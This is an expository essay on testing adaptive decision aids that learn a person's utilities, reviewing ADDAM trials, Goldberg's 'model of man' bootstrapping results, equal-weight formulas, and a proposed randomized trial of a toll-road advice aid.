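*Adaptive Utility Assessment in Dynamic Decision Processes* (Weisbrod, Davis and Freedy, 1977), the journal version of the study, describes the result as less deviation from the subjects' "own maximum expected utility". That description is right only if the program learned the subjects' actual utilities. If it didn't, a large deviation by an unaided subject could come from errors in the learned utilities rather than from his decisions.

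In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, Brown (2012) recalls advising an executive of Stanley Tools in 1961 to put a regional headquarters in southern Germany, based on a model of the economic criteria the executive had specified. The executive chose Geneva instead because it had an international school for his children. His choice deviated from the best option according to the model, but the model had left out something he cared about. Brown also argues that coherence, meaning that a person's judgements fit together logically, is necessary but not sufficient for an ideal choice, since many different sets of judgements are coherent.

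The low deviations do show that the aided reservists accepted most of the advice, which matters because an aid can't help people who ignore it.

### The case for consistency

Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues valued consistency even when a strategy might be wrong, because people who follow one strategy steadily can see where it fails and revise it. If they keep switching, they can't tell which strategy produced which result. In the later report, Davis and colleagues added that people tend to change tactics after four or five trials, which is usually too few to judge by.

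The toll-road example supports this argument. For a driver who values a minute at 60 pence, paying the 9-pound toll is worth it on average, even with a 20% chance of a jam. But any five trips have a 26% chance of including two or more jams, which would make paying look like a mistake. Over 200 trips, the chance that paying leaves the driver worse off overall is only about 3%.

However, people can revise a strategy only if they see its results. The operators in these two trials had no running score, because the researchers were still adding that feature or saving it for later studies. The trials therefore didn't test whether steadier operators later found better strategies. Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues also conceded that aiding does not eliminate biases, since the utility estimates may incorporate them. For example, the aid would advise an operator who always overused one sensor to keep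 overusing it.

### What the extra speed shows

The aided reservists filed 61 reports on average, compared with 47 for the unaided men. If everyone worked for the full 90 minutes, each round took about 89 seconds with advice and 115 without. Davis and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to reduced typing, because the aided men could accept a sensor from a list, while the unaided men had to type it in. They also thought that recognising a good option takes less effort than recalling one.

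A fairer comparison would give unaided operators a list to edit as well, perhaps of the sensors they placed in the previous round. Any remaining difference in speed would be better evidence that the recommendations helped people decide.

Producing more reports also doesn't necessarily mean producing better ones. The simulation contained the true positions of the trawler and the iceberg, so the researchers could have checked whether aided operators located them more accurately or at lower cost. Neither trial used this as a measure of performance.

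### Copying a person's average policy

The strongest reason to expect an aid like ADDAM to improve outcomes comes from research on human judgement. According to *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978), Bowman (1963) and other researchers assumed that people's intuitive decisions are right on average but contain a lot of random error. A formula fitted to many of a person's decisions keeps the average policy and removes most of the error. Decision researchers call this method bootstrapping.

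Fischer and colleagues describe an early success by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who taught people to value figures that differed in size, shape and colour. The experimenters had set the true values with a mathematical rule. People's judgements correlated with the true values at 0.84, and formulas fitted to those judgements correlated at 0.88.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their 11 scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the judgements from the same scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologist's judgements and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

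| Source of the judgement | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average judgement of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copying that average | 0.33 |
| Simple formula derived from actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

An equation from earlier research on judgement explains the small gain from copying:

accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

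- Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, here 0.46.
- Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge, here 0.77.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, here 0.68.
- C measures any skill that the linear formulas miss, here 0.08.

The first product is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which gives the judge an accuracy of about 0.29, close to the 0.28 in the table. The accuracy of the copy is G × Re, or 0.31. Copying removes the 0.77 factor for inconsistency, but also loses the 0.05 that came from skill outside the formula. If a judge has more of that skill, the copy can be less accurate than the judge. In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the copy 0.13, although the copy scored higher in five of the other six.

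The copies also did better than the psychologists when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a small set of patients and tested them on new patients. Copying the average judgement of all 29 psychologists didn't help, because averaging had already removed much of the random error.

A model built from a person's choices keeps the errors that person makes every time. Removing random error raised the typical correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, while a formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Most of the possible improvement therefore required information about outcomes, which an aid that learns only from choices doesn't have.

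Copying can even make decisions worse. The table shows two drivers who can each pay 6 pounds to save 15 minutes. Their random errors follow the logit rule with an error scale of 1 pound. The second is the driver described earlier, who wrongly believes the road saves 20 minutes.

| Driver | Pays when unaided | Average gain when unaided | Gain when always following the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
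| Values a minute at 60 pence and knows the saving | 95% | £2.86 | £3.00 |
| Values a minute at 35 pence and expects to save 20 minutes | 73% | −£0.55 | −£0.75 |

The second driver's random errors were useful because they sometimes led to the better road. An aid that recommends paying every day removes those errors but doesn't correct the driver's false belief.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviewed further studies in which the copies did at least as well as the judges. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a standard that everyone accepts, such as a diagnosis. It supports using an aid to help someone apply a sound policy more reliably, but it can't show that the policy is sound when the question is what that person should value.

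### The challenge from equal weights

If learned weights help mainly by removing random error, a formula with no learned weights might do as well. Slovic and colleagues report that Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found equal weights predicted well in most situations. With equal weights, the designer only has to choose the attributes, decide whether more of each is good or bad, and add them up.

Fischer and colleagues describe a test by Eils (1977), in which 24 groups of students judged ten hypothetical applicants for credit cards. Some groups assessed the applicants one feature at a time and gave each feature a weight. Their results agreed more closely with a bank's model than overall judgements did. When Eils replaced the groups' weights with equal ones, agreement improved further.

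Equal weights work best when good features tend to occur together. Suppose one attribute matters three times as much as another, and both have the same spread. The table shows how closely an equally weighted score follows the correct one.

| Correlation between the two attributes | Correlation between the equal-weight score and the correct score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

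A creditworthy applicant may have both a steady job and a good payment record, so the exact weights hardly matter. But on toll roads the faster option usually costs more, so the weights matter a great deal. Even equal weights imply a value of time, which depends on the scales the designer chooses. If time runs from 0 to 60 minutes and money from 0 to 10 pounds, equal weights value a minute at about 17 pence. If the money scale runs to 20 pounds, they value it at about 33 pence.

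A better simple baseline for the toll-road aid is therefore an aid that uses one value of time for all drivers. An aid that learns each person's utilities has to outperform this baseline to justify the extra data, the longer training and the risk of learning that person's mistakes.

### Tests with an independent score

A later test of ADDAM measured performance independently of the learned utilities. In a simulated anti-submarine exercise, operators earned points for locating the submarine correctly and lost points for wrong reports and for the sensors they used. Fischer and colleagues report that the aid raised average scores by about 88%.

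This is better evidence of improved decisions than the deviation scores, but it doesn't show that learning utilities caused the improvement. The aid also included a program that used Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the submarine's position. Better probabilities could have raised scores even if the learned utilities were useless. The percentage improvement also depends on where the scoring scale sets zero. A gain of 44 points is an 88% improvement on a score of 50, but only 8.8% on a score of 500.

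Slovic and colleagues noted that a sceptic might say such demonstrations show only that someone can design a simulated task in which a machine helps. They wanted research on why an aid helps, perhaps with simpler and cheaper systems.

Tests outside the laboratory are harder to run. Fischer and colleagues explain that important decisions often have no objective standard of success and happen only once, and that organisations seldom make the same decision with and without an aid. A good decision can also turn out badly by chance. Fischer and colleagues describe exercises at the National War College in which students with and without a decision aid reached the same general conclusion, but the teaching staff found the aided students' case far more compelling. This shows that an aid can make a decision more persuasive without changing it.

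An adaptive aid learns from repeated decisions, so its designers can average results over many trips to reduce the effect of luck.

### A plan for a better test

A trial of the toll-road aid could work as follows:

1. Record every driver's unaided choices for several weeks, then fix the estimates so that later advice can't influence them.
2. Before giving any advice, predict unaided choices in situations that the aid has not learned from, such as a new road or a much higher toll. Count both kinds of error, and compare the results with those of a simple rule such as "the driver always pays".
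3. Assign the drivers at random to receive no advice, advice from their own learned utilities, or advice from one value of time for everyone. Give all of them the same information and an equally quick way to choose.
4. Record the minutes each driver saves and the pounds each driver spends.
5. After three months, change the tolls or the traffic and keep measuring.

In the second step, the designer should hold back whole situations instead of random trips, which could be almost identical to those the program learned from.

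The third step separates the benefit of personal advice from the benefit of any sensible advice. If drivers do equally well when the advice uses one value of time for everyone, the learned utilities have added nothing. The designer should explain the advice to both aided groups, since explanations seemed to matter in 1974.

Recording minutes and pounds separately lets the designer judge the aid without relying on its own estimate of v. Suppose that drivers with personal advice save 12 more minutes a week than unaided drivers and spend 4 pounds more. Each extra minute saved costs them about 33 pence, which is worthwhile only for someone who values a minute at more than 33 pence. To judge each driver's result, the designer could use the highest toll that the driver said, before the trial, they would pay. Since such answers have their own biases, the designer should also report how the result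 changes if a minute is valued more or less highly.

When the designer asks drivers about trips on which they and the aid disagreed, it is better not to tell them which choice was the aid's, so that they are less likely to defend a choice simply because they made it. Fischer and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Betaque and Gorry (1971), in which a kidney specialist disagreed with a model of his own decisions on 6 of 28 hypothetical patients. He said the model's decision was at least as good as his in two of those cases.

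The last step tests whether what the aid has learned still applies when conditions change. If a new road has more lorries, an aid that mistook a dislike of lorries for a high value of time will start giving bad advice. The designer can count how many trips the aid takes to recover, and compare that with the unaided drivers and the simple alternative.

Such a trial needs many more people than the ADDAM studies had. If drivers' average results typically vary by 50 pence a trip, the trial needs about 100 drivers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 pence between them. With six in each group, as in 1975, the difference would have to be about 90 pence to have the same chance of being detected.

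### How some existing trials compare

The table compares the 1975 trial with three others: the remote-vehicle experiment by Steeb and colleagues, the wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues, and the test of GUIDE by Tiwari and colleagues.

| | ADDAM, 1975 | Remote vehicles, 1977 | Wildfire game, 2025 | GUIDE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 reservists | 8 guardsmen | 1,600 people | Simulated investors |
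| Learned each person's values | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparison with unaided people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome independent of the aid's estimates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival method | None | Equal weights | AI agent alone | Earlier methods and simpler questions |

Neither of the two recent trials tested an aid on real people with different goals. The wildfire game had real players, but they all had the same goal, and GUIDE learned different goals only from simulated investors.

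Only the remote-vehicle experiment tested learned values with real people, compared the aid with a simple alternative, and used an independent score. The aid's advice did not significantly improve scores. A trial as large as the wildfire game, in a task where people want different things, would be a much stronger test.
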